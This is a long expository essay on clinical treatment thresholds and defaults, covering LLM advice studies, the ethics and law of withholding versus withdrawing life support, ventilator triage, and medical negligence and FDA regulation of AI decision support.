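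A small shift isn't always a failure, since some tests may be sensible for the heart patient's chest discomfort whatever she prefers. Basu used two cases, and no clinician checked the ratings, so the study can't show how large the shift should have been. But it does give a good reason to distrust a model's statement that it has taken the patient's values into account. Making GPT-5.2 list those values before it reasoned about the case didn't help either, as its average shift became slightly smaller.

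### A threshold before anyone can ask

An alarm needs a threshold before the patient arrives. If the hospital doesn't choose one, the alarm fires either for everybody or for nobody, which amounts to a threshold of 0% or 100%. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask what the patient prefers, or the patient may be unable to answer. The same problem arises with language models when a user states no preference. In such cases in Basu's study, GPT-5.2 rated its own advice 3.5 for aggressiveness on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2.0. So somebody other than the patient has to choose a default.

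Showing patients only the facts doesn't avoid this problem. *Decisions on statin therapy by patients' opinions about survival gains* cites evidence that patients were less likely to collect a statin prescription when the benefit was described as a gain in survival rather than as a reduction in absolute risk. Whoever designs the screen has to choose one of these descriptions or decide which comes first.

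Defaults can also shape the patient preferences that are supposed to replace them. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three forms for recording their wishes about future care. According to The Decision Lab's *How defaults increased comfort-oriented end-of-life care by 16%*, 77% kept comfort-oriented care when it was already ticked, 57% kept life-extending care when that was ticked, and 61% chose comfort when nothing was ticked. Halpern's explanation, in CHIBE's *Default Options Influence End-Of-Life-Care Preferences* (2013), is that patients can't be expected to have deep-seated preferences about choices they rarely encounter.

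*Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar effect among cancer patients in China, where 32.6% kept comfort care when it was the default, but only 16.3% chose it on a form with no default. If many patients have no settled view of how to balance acting against refraining, their answers may partly reflect the designer's own suggestion.

These results weaken the claim that the patient already has an answer and the software only has to find it, but they don't show that the designer's answer is better. Many patients rejected whichever option was preselected, and those patients at least seem to have had a view that a fixed setting would have ignored.

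### Publishing and overriding the default

The best reply is that a default can be public, the institution using the software can choose it, and patients and clinicians can override it. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 article in NEJM AI, proposes "Values In the Model" labels for this purpose. As *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains, testers would run each tool on a library of cases that put values in conflict. The label would show, for example, whether the tool leans towards aggressive treatment and whether its choices are closer to those of patients or insurers.

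When institutions choose a tool's default, that choice has to be published. For a 60-year-old man with back pain, a tool used by a hospital that earns money from each scan might recommend an MRI, while an insurer's tool might recommend waiting and physical therapy. Both recommendations are defensible, and both follow a default chosen by an institution. Without a label, neither the man nor his doctor can see that money may have influenced the advice.

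A single aggressiveness score on a language model's label would mislead, because GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4.0 in Basu's heart case but 3.0 in the cancer case. The label would also need frequent revision, since the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that it could become outdated with the next version.

How easily people can override a default depends on what the software does. If an alarm only calls a doctor to the bedside, the patient can still decline antibiotics, but if no alarm sounds, she may never learn she had a decision to make. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for calling a doctor than for starting a drug, although alert fatigue limits how low the threshold for calling can go. The argument changes when a protocol starts treatment automatically, because a false alarm then also bypasses the patient.

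The patient cannot set the whole balance either, because she has no special authority over how much resistant infections in other people should count. It makes sense for her to judge the harm and benefit to herself, and for the hospital or a public body to set e, the term for harm to others in the threshold formula.

A designer who accepts this view should keep the risk estimate separate from the cut-off, so that a hospital can change the cut-off without altering the estimate. The software should show the current setting, who chose it and why. Where there is time, it should prompt for the patient's preferences and use the published default if she has none. A language model should prompt for what matters to the patient before it recommends anything, or else include the preference that would reverse its advice. Before release, the designer should run the same cases with opposite preferences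 and have clinicians check whether the recommendations change where they should.

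## Withholding and withdrawing treatment in ethics and law

Many doctors want a stronger reason to take a patient off a ventilator than they would have needed never to put her on it. People who accept the equivalence thesis think this is a mistake. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012), in *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care*, describe the thesis as the claim that, other things being equal, doctors may withdraw a treatment if they could permissibly have withheld it, and vice versa. The thesis leaves open when either is permissible, so even someone who thinks doctors should almost never let a patient die can accept it. If the thesis is true, designers of a tool that recommends treatments need a special reason to give it different thresholds for starting and stopping the same treatment.

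### The case for equivalence

Wilkinson and Savulescu describe a fictional Mr W, who has pneumonia and a rapidly worsening neurological disease. He is too breathless and drowsy to say what he wants. His wife tells the intensive care consultant by phone that she doesn't believe he would want intensive care, so the consultant decides not to admit him. But a junior doctor has misunderstood the instructions and already put Mr W on a ventilator. The consultant is now reluctant to stop ventilation and compromises by deciding to reduce the support as Mr W improves but never to increase it.

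The consultant's reasons for not treating Mr W were his illness and his probable wishes, and neither changed during the phone call. But Mr W stabilised on the ventilator, which may have improved his chances. Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019), in *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, describe a case in which the prognosis doesn't change. Paula is born at 23 weeks with a 40% chance of survival and, if she survives, a 15–20% chance of severe neurological impairment. Her doctors would have agreed not to resuscitate her, but her parents had little time to think during the quick labour and asked for everything possible. A week later the estimates are the same, and her parents have decided that intensive care is wrong for her. The doctors now refuse to stop unless her outlook gets much worse. Anyone who defends them has to explain why her parents could have made this choice at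 birth but can't make it a week later.

Rejecting equivalence can also make a patient's life depend on an accident. If Paula's ventilator came loose, doctors who would refuse to disconnect it might feel free not to reconnect it.

The most important practical argument against preferring withholding to withdrawing is that this preference can leave some patients untreated. A doctor who expects to be unable to stop a treatment has a reason not to try it, even if a few days would show whether it works. A rule that protects patients already on ventilators can therefore deprive other patients of the chance to try one. Wilkinson and colleagues call the irrational preference for withholding "withdrawal aversion", and think it also keeps some patients on treatment that no longer helps them. It's hard to measure how often doctors hold back for this reason, since hospitals rarely record why doctors didn't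 start a treatment.

Some doctors prefer withdrawing treatment to withholding it, because 24 or 48 hours of treatment shows how the patient responds. This is consistent with the equivalence thesis, which applies only when other things are equal, because a doctor who has tried the treatment knows more than one who withheld it.

Professional bodies mostly agree with the thesis. Wilkinson and Savulescu cite a survey of guidelines and decision aids in which 28 of the 29 documents that discussed the question called withholding and withdrawing ethically or legally equivalent. *Burying our mistakes* gives the reasoning behind guidance from the American Medical Association and the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. If a treatment isn't in the patient's best interests, that justifies stopping it as much as withholding it.

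### Whether starting a treatment creates a claim to it

In 1994 Daniel Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman offered a counterexample to the equivalence thesis, which *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?* (Emmerich and Gordjin, 2018) examines in detail. Infant twins, Prima and Secunda, have carbon monoxide poisoning, and the hospital has one ventilator. Their doctors in effect toss a coin, and Prima gets it. Before the treatment has had any effect, the parents arrive and ask the doctors to treat Secunda instead, because she cries less. The doctors could permissibly have withheld the ventilator from Prima a minute earlier, so the equivalence thesis seems to imply that they may take it away now, but doing so looks wrong.

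Sulmasy and Sugarman conclude in *Are withholding and withdrawing therapy always morally equivalent?* that a patient who needs an effective treatment has a claim to continue it once it has started. They base this on Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which people can acquire a right to something by getting it first. Patients can waive the claim, and doctors may sometimes override it to treat someone with a much better chance of survival.

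In *Are withholding and withdrawing therapy always morally equivalent? A reply to Sulmasy and Sugarman*, Harris (1994) answers that Nozick's theory doesn't automatically favour whoever got there first. He also thinks the parents' reason is unjust, so the doctors should ignore it whenever the parents arrive. If he is right, the example compares a fair decision to withhold with an unfair decision to withdraw, and the unfairness explains why switching seems wrong.

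Emmerich and Gordjin test this by changing the order of events. Suppose the parents are there from the start, a junior doctor treats Secunda at their request, and a senior doctor arrives before either twin's condition has changed. On Sulmasy and Sugarman's view, Secunda now has a claim to the ventilator. Harris's view suggests that the senior doctor may take it back and toss a coin. If nobody had made a fair decision first, Emmerich and Gordjin would let the parents' choice stand, which they consider morally bad but not forbidden.

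Many people's hesitation to withdraw Secunda's treatment in order to hold a coin toss doesn't establish that she has a claim to continued treatment. Reopening decisions while two babies are dying wastes time, and a hospital that allows it invites further challenges. Someone who considers withholding and withdrawing treatment morally equivalent can take these ordinary bad consequences into account.

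A doctor's duty of care might be a better basis for the claim than property. Wilkinson and Savulescu answer this argument with the example of an emergency doctor who is interviewing a moderately unwell patient and can't finish the interview when somebody arrives in cardiac arrest. The example shows that much greater urgency outweighs an existing relationship, but it leaves open whether the relationship counts between two patients in equal danger.

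Another critic, Lars Ursin, argues that patients build plans around a treatment once they have it, so withdrawing it restricts their freedom more than withholding it would. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that an unconscious patient on a ventilator makes no such plans, and that where stopping does frustrate someone's plans, other things aren't equal. They accept several such exceptions. The patient's outlook may have changed since treatment began, or her family may be willing to forgo a treatment but not to stop it. An artificial leg may have become hers. Removing a pacemaker against her will would mean restraining her and operating on her, which is much worse than refusing to implant one.

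The thesis is useful in practice because a doctor who is willing to withhold a treatment but unwilling to stop it has to say what else differs between the two cases. But with so many exceptions, a critic could complain that the thesis is impossible to refute, since its defenders can attribute every counterexample to some further difference.

### When removing life support is killing

People who think killing is worse than letting die can accept the equivalence thesis if a doctor who turns off a ventilator only lets the patient die. Foot and Quinn disagree about how to classify removing a barrier to harm. McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looks for a test to distinguish some removals from others.

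*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, describes examples of withdrawing aid. Someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put there. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, he kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he lets the jumper die. Similarly, an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's ventilator kills the patient, whereas a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die.

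On McMahan's account, removing aid is letting die only if two conditions hold. The person who removes the aid must have provided it or be acting for the provider, and the aid must either not be working yet or still require something from the provider. A ventilator that runs by itself can meet the second condition because it continues to use the hospital's resources.

The enemy's malice could be distorting these judgements, as malice may in Rachels's bathtub cases, so *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* compares two men with the same motive. Each moves a net to save his wife, but one moves his own net and the other takes a net belonging to the person about to jump. Only the man who takes the other person's net seems to do harm.

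*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that ownership is already a moral matter. If turning off a ventilator counts as letting die because the hospital was entitled to turn it off, nobody can use that classification to show that turning it off was permissible. The article proposes a different test, under which you let something happen if it would have happened even if you had made no decision. By this test, switching off a ventilator causes the death, because the ventilator would otherwise have kept running. Removing a feeding tube also causes a death, while failing to hang another bag of food when the last one runs out only allows it.

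The article still concludes that doctors may withdraw whatever they could have withheld, because it rejects the idea that killing is in itself worse than letting die. In one of its examples, a machine gives a dying patient a drug to which his body has adapted, so stopping the drug will kill him by shock. The drug turns out not to prolong his life, and even if it continues, he will lose consciousness in a few minutes and die without waking. If stopping the machine made things slightly better for him, it would be strange to insist that the doctors leave it running because stopping it would be killing.

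On both accounts, a doctor may therefore switch off a hospital's ventilator when it would have been right not to use it. The accounts differ more on lethal injections. If withdrawing life support is killing and is often permissible, the fact that lethal injections kill is not enough reason to forbid them all.

### Murder charges and the right to refuse

American and British courts have usually avoided this difficulty by calling withdrawal an omission. In the California Court of Appeal's *Barber v. Superior Court* (1983), two doctors faced charges of murder and conspiracy. Their patient, Clarence Herbert, had a cardiac arrest after surgery and suffered severe brain damage. His family asked the hospital in writing to take him off all the machines. The doctors removed the ventilator, but he kept breathing, so two days later they removed the tubes that supplied food and fluids, and he died.

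The court compared each pulsation of a ventilator to a dose given by hand, so disconnecting the machine was like withholding the next dose. A person is guilty of an omission only if they had a duty to act, and the court held that doctors have no duty to continue a treatment once it has proved ineffective. It treated tube feeding the same way and blocked the prosecution.

On its own, this argument covers cases it shouldn't. If disconnecting a ventilator only withholds the next dose, then an enemy who unplugs it also only withholds a dose, which he never had a duty to provide. McMahan's distinction between providers and other people distinguishes the enemy's act from a provider's.

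In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords considered whether doctors could stop tube-feeding Anthony Bland, who had been in a persistent vegetative state since the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989. Lord Goff said that a doctor who discontinues life support allows the patient to die of his existing condition, while an intruder who switches it off interferes with someone else's treatment. According to The Independent's law report, the House held that a doctor may not actively cause a death, but that stopping futile treatment of a permanently unconscious patient is a lawful omission if responsible medical opinion supports it.

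Lord Browne-Wilkinson relied less on this label. He asked, as quoted in *Procedures on Withdrawal of Life Support Treatment*, how far doctors had a right to keep invading Bland's body without his consent. If they had no right to continue feeding him, they couldn't breach a duty by stopping. On this reasoning, continuing a treatment needs as much justification as starting it. Lord Mustill agreed with the result but feared it left the law "morally and intellectually misshapen", because he saw no ethical difference between letting Bland die this way and killing him.

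In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), Nancy Cruzan's parents wanted to stop her tube feeding, but Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. The US Supreme Court assumed that a competent person has a right to refuse such treatment, but upheld Missouri's rule by five votes to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist argued that a mistaken decision to continue treatment leaves time to correct the mistake, whereas a mistaken decision to withdraw it is irreversible.

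The irreversibility of death is a reason for caution about letting patients die, but it doesn't distinguish withdrawing treatment from withholding it. Mistakenly deciding not to ventilate someone who can't breathe is as final as mistakenly taking them off a ventilator. In his dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that continuing treatment by mistake also does irreversible harm, and that a rule against stopping treatment might discourage doctors from starting it.

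In *Vacco v. Quill*, the Supreme Court made an argument about intent, but it also based the right to refuse treatment on bodily integrity and freedom from unwanted touching. This right lets a patient stop a ventilator or refuse one from the start, but it doesn't let anyone else remove a ventilator she wants.

Later British cases put more emphasis on whether giving the treatment is justified. In *Aintree v James* (2013), doctors sought permission to withhold several treatments from a seriously ill man if he got worse. Lady Hale said the question was whether giving a treatment would be in his best interests, not whether withholding or withdrawing it would be. If a treatment is not in the patient's best interests, doctors may not lawfully start or continue it. In *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need not ask a court before stopping tube feeding if they follow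 the law and professional guidance and everyone agrees about the patient's best interests.

### Timers on ventilators

Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 rejects this approach. It lets doctors withhold treatment from a dying patient who doesn't want her life prolonged, but forbids them to withdraw continuous treatment, such as ventilation, if she would probably die as a result. Doctors may decline to start the next session of a cyclical treatment, such as dialysis, or to restart a continuous treatment that stopped by accident. The Act therefore accepts the result that Wilkinson and colleagues think absurd in Paula's case.

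Many authorities interpret Jewish religious law as forbidding a physical intervention that hastens a dying patient's death. One proposed solution is a ventilator with a timer, which makes a continuous treatment cyclical. If nobody resets the timer, the ventilator switches itself off, and doctors can then decide not to start another cycle.

The *Barber* court similarly divided ventilation into separate pulsations, but it only redescribed the treatment, whereas a timer changes the machine. Wilkinson and Savulescu doubt that a timer can make a moral difference, because installing one is an act that leads to an earlier death. They imagine a pump that injects a lethal dose of potassium every 24 hours unless somebody deactivates it, and staff who let it run couldn't excuse themselves by saying they did nothing.

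The pump example shows that a timer does not remove responsibility. It is a weaker objection to using timers at all, because potassium would kill almost anyone, whereas a patient whose ventilator stops is left with the disease she already had. A patient who rejects withdrawal on religious grounds may prefer a ventilator with a timer to no ventilator. That gives her doctors a reason to offer one, whatever they think of the distinction between withholding and withdrawing treatment.

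### What clinicians believe and do

In surveys that Wilkinson and Savulescu cite, belief in equivalence was much less common among clinicians than in the guidelines:

| Clinicians surveyed | Share who saw no ethical difference |
| --- | --- |
| 148 intensive care staff in Sweden, 1992 | 37% |
| UK nurses, mid-1990s | 20% |
| US doctors and nurses, 1990s | 30–40% |
| Neonatal physicians in 10 European countries, published in 2000 | 21–54% |
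| 49 intensive care doctors in Oxfordshire, 2010 | 39% |

In the last survey, which Wilkinson and Savulescu conducted themselves, only 35% of doctors thought withholding and withdrawing treatment were legally equivalent, although the House of Lords had decided *Bland* 17 years earlier.

Doctors also seem to want more certainty before withdrawing treatment than before withholding it. In one British study, doctors refused some patients intensive care because of a poor prognosis, and about 80% of those patients died. In another, 99% of patients died after doctors withdrew active treatment. The gap doesn't measure withdrawal aversion directly, because doctors know more about a patient they have treated for a week and because withdrawal itself causes some of the deaths.

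Wilkinson and Savulescu think doctors are more reluctant to withdraw treatment than to withhold it mainly because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. They estimate how many intensive care beds earlier withdrawal would free. England and Wales had about 80,800 intensive care admissions a year, and doctors withdrew all active treatment from 9.9% of these patients. If a quarter of those decisions came one day sooner, about 2,000 bed days would be freed, enough for 400 patients at five days each. Intensive care reduces such patients' risk of death by perhaps 25 percentage points, so about 100 more people might live. This is an upper estimate, since a free bed helps only if somebody who needs it is waiting. But saving 100 lives by ending treatment one day sooner would be a substantial benefit, and nearly all the patients whose treatment ended sooner would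 have died anyway.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose an equivalence test to detect the bias. A doctor treating one patient imagines that another arrives tomorrow with the same illness, prognosis and preferences. If she would withhold treatment from the second, she should be willing to withdraw it from the first.

Another of their tests applies to Mr W, whose consultant would neither increase his support nor withdraw it. The test is whether the consultant would reduce the support to its present level if Mr W were already on a higher one. If not, he is probably favouring whatever level the patient happens to be on.

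In a time-limited trial, the doctor offers intensive care for 48 or 72 hours, says at the start what would count as a response, and stops if there isn't one. This makes it less risky to try a treatment that may not work, so it should help patients whom a cautious doctor would otherwise turn away. It also lets the family prepare. Choosing the period is difficult, because a patient who would have improved on the fifth day will die if treatment stops on the third.

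### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

In Wilkinson and Savulescu's examples, two doctors each have one intensive care bed left. The first has two emergency department patients who will both die without it. North has a 50% chance of surviving with intensive care and South has a 90% chance, so she gives South the bed and North dies. The second doctor has already put West, who has a 50% chance, on a ventilator when East arrives with a 90% chance. He takes West off it, and West dies. When Wilkinson and Savulescu put a version of these cases to the Oxfordshire doctors, 83% agreed that the patient with the better chance should get the bed in the first case, but only 9% agreed in the second.

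The usual justifications for withdrawing ventilation don't apply to West. Joebges and Biller-Andorno explain in *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (2020) that doctors ordinarily withdraw it when it is no longer medically indicated or the patient doesn't want it. West hasn't refused the ventilator, and it may well save him. Wilkinson and Savulescu knew of no British precedent for withdrawing life support on any ground except the patient's best interests. English negligence law also protects doctors who do what a responsible body of their colleagues would do, so a doctor who reallocates a ventilator is at legal risk partly because so few other doctors would do the same.

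Consent is missing in North's case too. Doctors often refuse an intensive care bed by phone, and the family may never hear why. Wilkinson and Savulescu think both families deserve an explanation but neither should have a veto, because if families had one, rationing would fall mostly on the patients with the least articulate relatives. This is a good argument for treating the families alike, but it doesn't settle whether West has a stronger complaint than North.

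The doctrine of double effect doesn't distinguish between the two doctors either. Neither needs a patient to die, and both would be glad if the patient survived without the bed.

The best argument for reallocation is that people would choose it in advance. Someone who doesn't know whether he will be West or East has a 25% chance of surviving if the first patient to arrive keeps the bed, and a 45% chance if the bed goes to the patient with the better outlook. First come, first served also favours people who live near a hospital or know how to get into one.

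But these figures assume that West has only just started. Suppose the shortage lasts for weeks, patients like East keep arriving, and each needs the ventilator for ten days. The ventilator then saves 0.09 lives a day on average. If West still has a 50% chance but needs only four more days, taking him off gives up 0.5 expected lives to gain 0.36. If he needs eight more days, taking him off gains 0.72. Someone who accepts equivalence can therefore often leave patients on their ventilators because they need them for only a few more days, regardless of who came first.

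Many American states had accepted some reallocation of ventilators by the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found adult guidelines in 26 states, 22 of which discussed withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Colorado's guideline allowed this only after 14 to 21 days. Fifteen guidelines recommended a triage committee separate from the treating doctors, but the guidelines rarely explained how to tell families or whether the decisions would be legal.

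*Prioritising 'already-scarce' intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, a South African proposal, combines such a team with time-limited trials. Doctors would tell each patient and family at admission that the ventilator is for a trial period. The period would be long enough to avoid moving ventilators between patients before anyone could benefit. Agreement at that stage is weak consent because the alternative may be death, but the patient cannot then reasonably expect unlimited use.

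Members of the public who discussed taking a patient off a ventilator in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* were reluctant at first. They generally came to accept it if the patient wasn't improving significantly and the ventilator might save somebody else, though some rejected it altogether.

Some disabled people use their own ventilators and might bring them to hospital. In *Against Personal Ventilator Reallocation*, Reynolds, Guidry-Grimes and Savin (2020) argue that taking a person's ventilator would be an assault on their bodily and social integrity, and that triage protocols should explicitly forbid it. McMahan's account supports them, since it implies that a hospital kills the patient if it takes away a ventilator it didn't provide.

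### Software that starts, continues or stops treatment

The equivalence thesis doesn't require identical thresholds for starting and stopping, because stopping can do harm of its own. Let s be that harm, as when a patient's body has adapted to a drug. If the harm and benefit of the drug are otherwise as before, continuing is better than stopping when

p × benefit − (1 − p) × harm > −s

so the threshold for continuing is

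p* = (harm − s)/(harm + benefit)

If a drug does 1 unit of harm to a patient without the disease and 9 units of good to a patient with it, and stopping the drug does 0.3 units of harm (s), doctors should start it above a 10% chance of disease and continue it above 7%. Someone with withdrawal aversion might continue it down to 3%. A patient with a 5% chance would then stay on the drug, although stopping would leave her 0.2 units better off on average. A designer who accepts equivalence can set the threshold for continuing below the threshold for starting, but only by as much as the real harm of stopping justifies.

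Testers can apply the equivalence test to software by giving the program two descriptions of a patient that differ only in whether treatment has begun, and checking whether its advice changes. They have to keep the prognosis the same in both, because being on a ventilator is normally a sign of severe illness and a week's response to treatment is useful evidence. A program that learned from doctors' past decisions could easily fail, since it might copy their greater reluctance to stop treatment than to withhold it.

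If Sulmasy and Sugarman are right, software that allocates scarce beds should give some priority to patients who already have one. Their argument gives much less reason to change the software's advice when nobody else needs the bed, because a patient's claim to continue treatment doesn't make a useless treatment worth having. On McMahan's account, allocation software also needs a record of who owns each ventilator, so that it never counts a patient's own ventilator as one the hospital can reassign.

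People who want patients to set the balance can accept different thresholds for withholding and withdrawing treatment when a patient would rather never start a treatment than have it stopped. Software should ask about this preference before treatment begins, while she can still decline a trial, and shouldn't substitute her doctor's aversion to withdrawal for her own view.

Software can also run a time-limited trial by recording the treatment goals on the first day and comparing the patient's progress with those goals on the third. A designer could make the treatment order expire automatically, like the ventilator timer, but then a missed notification might end a treatment that was working. It would be safer to continue the treatment and require a named clinician to decide by a deadline, with a second alert going to a colleague if the clinician doesn't. A tool that recommends starting a treatment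 but never prompts a review leaves clinicians to continue it out of habit, and withdrawal aversion does most harm in that situation.

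## Legal liability for following, ignoring or omitting a recommendation

Under English and American common law, a doctor who does nothing while a patient gets worse may be liable for substantial damages, because doctors owe their patients a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care of them. A stranger who watches someone drown usually has no such duty and so isn't liable, even if there was a rope within reach. To win a negligence claim, a patient has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard it required, and injured her as a result.

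### Negligence by act and by omission

The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) explains the general rule as a distinction between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. A court asks what would have happened if the defendant had never got involved. In one case the judgment describes, a fire brigade was liable because it turned off a building's sprinklers and the fire then destroyed the building, leaving the owner worse off. In another, a brigade that couldn't find enough working hydrants to save a chapel wasn't liable, because its failures made things no worse than if it had stayed away.

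The common-law rule that people generally have no duty to help others is close to Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them, but it matters much less inside a hospital. The rule has exceptions, for example when someone has taken on responsibility for protecting another person. Courts have also long held that an emergency department owes a duty to anyone who comes in ill or injured, even before treatment starts. Once there is a duty, courts judge both acts and omissions by whether a reasonably competent clinician would have behaved the same way. Giving penicillin to a patient with a known allergy can be negligent, and so can leaving sepsis untreated.

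The UK Supreme Court's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) shows how far this duty reaches. Michael Darnley went to an emergency department in May 2010 after a blow to the head. He told the receptionist that he felt about to collapse. The receptionist said he would have to wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would normally have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and got worse about 45 minutes later. By the time surgeons operated, he had permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that he would have stayed if he had known the real waiting time, and that earlier surgery would have led to a nearly full recovery.

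The Court of Appeal had rejected his claim, partly because it thought a receptionist had no duty to advise on waiting times. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The hospital's duty began when the receptionist booked him in, and it included taking reasonable care not to give him misleading information. The receptionist's lack of medical training didn't matter, since the hospital had made receptionists the first point of contact. The Court accepted, though, that pressure on emergency departments could often be relevant to whether someone was careless.

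The hospital would probably have owed Darnley the same duty if a screen in the waiting room had shown him the wrong waiting time. The case is harder if triage software underrates a head injury and the receptionist truthfully tells the patient that he will wait four hours. The patient would then have to show that the hospital was careless in choosing the software or in relying on it without a nurse's check.

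### When a doctor follows or rejects the advice

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, set out what happens when a doctor follows or rejects software's treatment recommendation. The recommendation may be standard care (what competent doctors would ordinarily do) or unusual, and it may be right or wrong for the patient. They assume that a doctor who rejects unusual advice gives standard care instead.

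| Software recommends | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard care, which is right | Good outcome, no liability | Injury, liability |
| Standard care, which is wrong | Injury, no liability | Good outcome, no liability |
| Unusual care, which is right | Good outcome, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Unusual care, which is wrong | Injury, liability | Good outcome, no liability |

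In both cells with liability, the doctor departed from standard care and the patient was injured. The software's advice does not affect liability, so a doctor who gives standard care is not liable even if the software recommended something else.

Suppose a tool recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients, and this dose is right for 90 of them while the standard dose is right for the other 10. If the doctor always follows the tool, 10 patients are injured and all of them may have a claim. If she always rejects it, 90 patients are injured and none has a claim. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would use the tool just to confirm what she already planned to do.

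Whether this favours acting or refraining depends on the standard. The woman with the new hip has possible sepsis, so the guideline allows her doctor up to three hours to investigate. If the doctor waits two hours and the infection gets worse, the guideline is a good defence. If sepsis had been probable, waiting two hours would have departed from standard care.

The table makes standard care look more definite than it is. In England, the *Bolam* test protects doctors who do what a responsible body of their colleagues would do. A panel of British legal experts said in July that this test still applies when clinicians use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The panel also accepted that a professional can be negligent by failing to use AI, as Frank and Costa report in *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (2026).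 So if enough hospitals adopt a sepsis alarm, working without one could become substandard. Until then, doctors can't be sure whether it is. Lawyers Weekly's *Medical negligence in the age of AI diagnostics* says that Australian doctors can defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted practice, but that there is no settled practice yet for new AI tools. It also warns that a clinician who defers to an algorithm without adequate review hasn't met her duty.

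In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, and their judgments may not match the table. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories. The software recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. When the software had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, which matches the table. But when it had recommended unusual care, they didn't judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care than for accepting it.

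This suggests that the penalty for following unusual advice may be smaller than the table implies, because jurors give some credit for accepting the software's advice. But the participants read a short scenario alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses describe standard care and then deliberate together, which could bring verdicts closer to the table.

In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had overlooked an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if it had missed it too. A warning therefore seems to make it legally riskier for a doctor to refrain from acting. This is reasonable if the system's warnings are usually right, but a system that flags nearly every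 scan will flag most of the ones doctors get wrong, so its warning is weak evidence that the doctor was at fault.

### Defensive medicine

Defensive medicine means choosing care to avoid being sued rather than to benefit the patient. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, cites a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, 93% of whom said they practised defensive medicine. The figure is self-reported and comes from a period of high insurance costs, so it shows that the practice was widespread but not how much unnecessary care resulted.

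The usual result is more testing, because a patient with a missed cancer is much more likely to sue than one who had a needless scan. The treatment threshold shows how this can hurt patients. With a harm of 1 unit and a benefit of 9, a doctor should give antibiotics above a 10% chance of sepsis. Suppose that she also fears a lawsuit over a missed case as much as 10 units of harm. Her threshold falls to

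1/(1 + 9 + 10) = 5%

Among the patients with lung disease who set off the alert on the ward of 1,000, about 6% had sepsis. This doctor would treat them all, even though treatment leaves them 24 units worse off as a group. To protect herself, she would be giving extra weight to harms of omission, the opposite of what the doctrine of doing and allowing recommends.

Defensive medicine can also reinforce itself. If most doctors order a scan because they fear lawsuits, the scan becomes standard care, and a doctor who omits it for good reasons then risks being held liable. Software trained on past records may reproduce this pattern and recommend the scan for everyone. Alarms add to the pressure because they leave a record. A patient's lawyer can find out exactly when a doctor dismissed a sepsis alert, but there is no equally clear record of which antibiotics a patient didn't need.

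Fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to provide more care. But it also leads some to avoid risky operations or turn away patients with complicated illnesses, which harms those patients by omission.

### Regulation of alarms in the United States

In the United States, under FDA guidance, decision-support software for clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from the kind of medical information clinicians ordinarily discuss. It must support a professional's decision without dictating it, and the professional must be able to check the basis for the recommendation independently.

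Time-critical software, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the last condition. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, removed most of the language under which such software also failed the third condition automatically. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions, so a sepsis alarm still doesn't qualify. The FDA argues that urgency increases automation bias, but it cites only a 2004 conference paper for this.

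As a result, software that warns against a treatment often faces lighter regulation than software that calls for one. Alerts about drug allergies and interactions can meet all four conditions, while an alarm that calls a doctor to a patient with sepsis can't. The FDA isn't trying to discourage action, since its test is about time. Still, a developer can avoid device regulation by predicting a patient's risk over the next year instead of the next 24 hours, or by leaving out the alarm altogether, and no regulator reviews that omission. But reviewing the alarms that developers do build should catch some that would have missed too many patients.

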